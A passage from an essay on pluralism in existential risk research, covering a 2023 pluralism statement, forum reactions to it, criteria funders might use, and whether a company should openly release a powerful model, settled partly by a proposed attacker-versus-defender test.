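A funder could use several of these ideas for different purposes, such as the hazard and vulnerability method to protect food supplies and Kasirzadeh's distinction to decide what AI regulators should monitor. In Futerman, Beard and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), 18 researchers argue that the field needs this kind of variety. The signatories disagree about a good deal, since they include both Thorstad and Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's institute.

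Advocates of pluralism argue mainly that the evidence is too thin to justify a single approach, so it is prudent to pursue several. They add that people who disagree can together find ideas they would not have found alone, and can form political coalitions when their aims overlap. They also want to spread the power to support research among more people instead of leaving it to a few funders. They accept that this would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities.

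When Futerman posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter reasonably asked the signatories to specify which neglected views deserved another look and which should stay neglected. Another complained that, in practice, calls for diversity meant more left-wing environmentalism, and asked whether the signatories would welcome people who wanted China to invade Taiwan. Futerman called this a misrepresentation, and little in the statement supports the complaint. A third commenter pointed out that even among groups with unconventional views, those that campaign most loudly tend to crowd out the rest.

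The tests suggest that funders could support an approach if its advocates make a claim that others can check, or find a danger that existing methods miss. Avin's classification would qualify because it shows that different disasters threaten the same systems. A theory whose supporters could explain any event equally well would not qualify, whatever their politics. Funders could still support work on values, but they would have to judge it by its arguments.

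Pluralism is harder to sustain when someone has to make a single decision. Suppose a company wants to let anyone download a powerful new model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience would favour releasing it, so that more people can use it to find and repair weaknesses. Someone worried about decisive risk would want to keep it closed. The company has to choose one or the other, whereas a foundation can divide its money between the two views.

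Part of this dispute is about facts. The company could give the model to one team of attackers and one of defenders in an isolated environment, and measure which side gains more. Both camps should say beforehand what result would change their minds. Suppose they agree to keep the model closed if attackers gain more than defenders can repair within three months. A clear result would then settle the factual part of the argument, though people who fear a much more capable successor might still object to the precedent of releasing this one.

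The rest is about values and authority. Even if the experiment showed that release would prevent many ordinary crimes but slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe, people would still disagree about whether to accept that tradeoff. Somebody then needs the authority to decide, and the losing side needs a way to appeal. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023), a group of researchers wrote and evaluated stories about their own field's future. The paper concluded that the field needed mechanisms for resolving conflicts and more thought about how to tell whether it was making progress. If researchers keep several frameworks but never create such mechanisms, whoever controls the model or the money will go on choosing between them.
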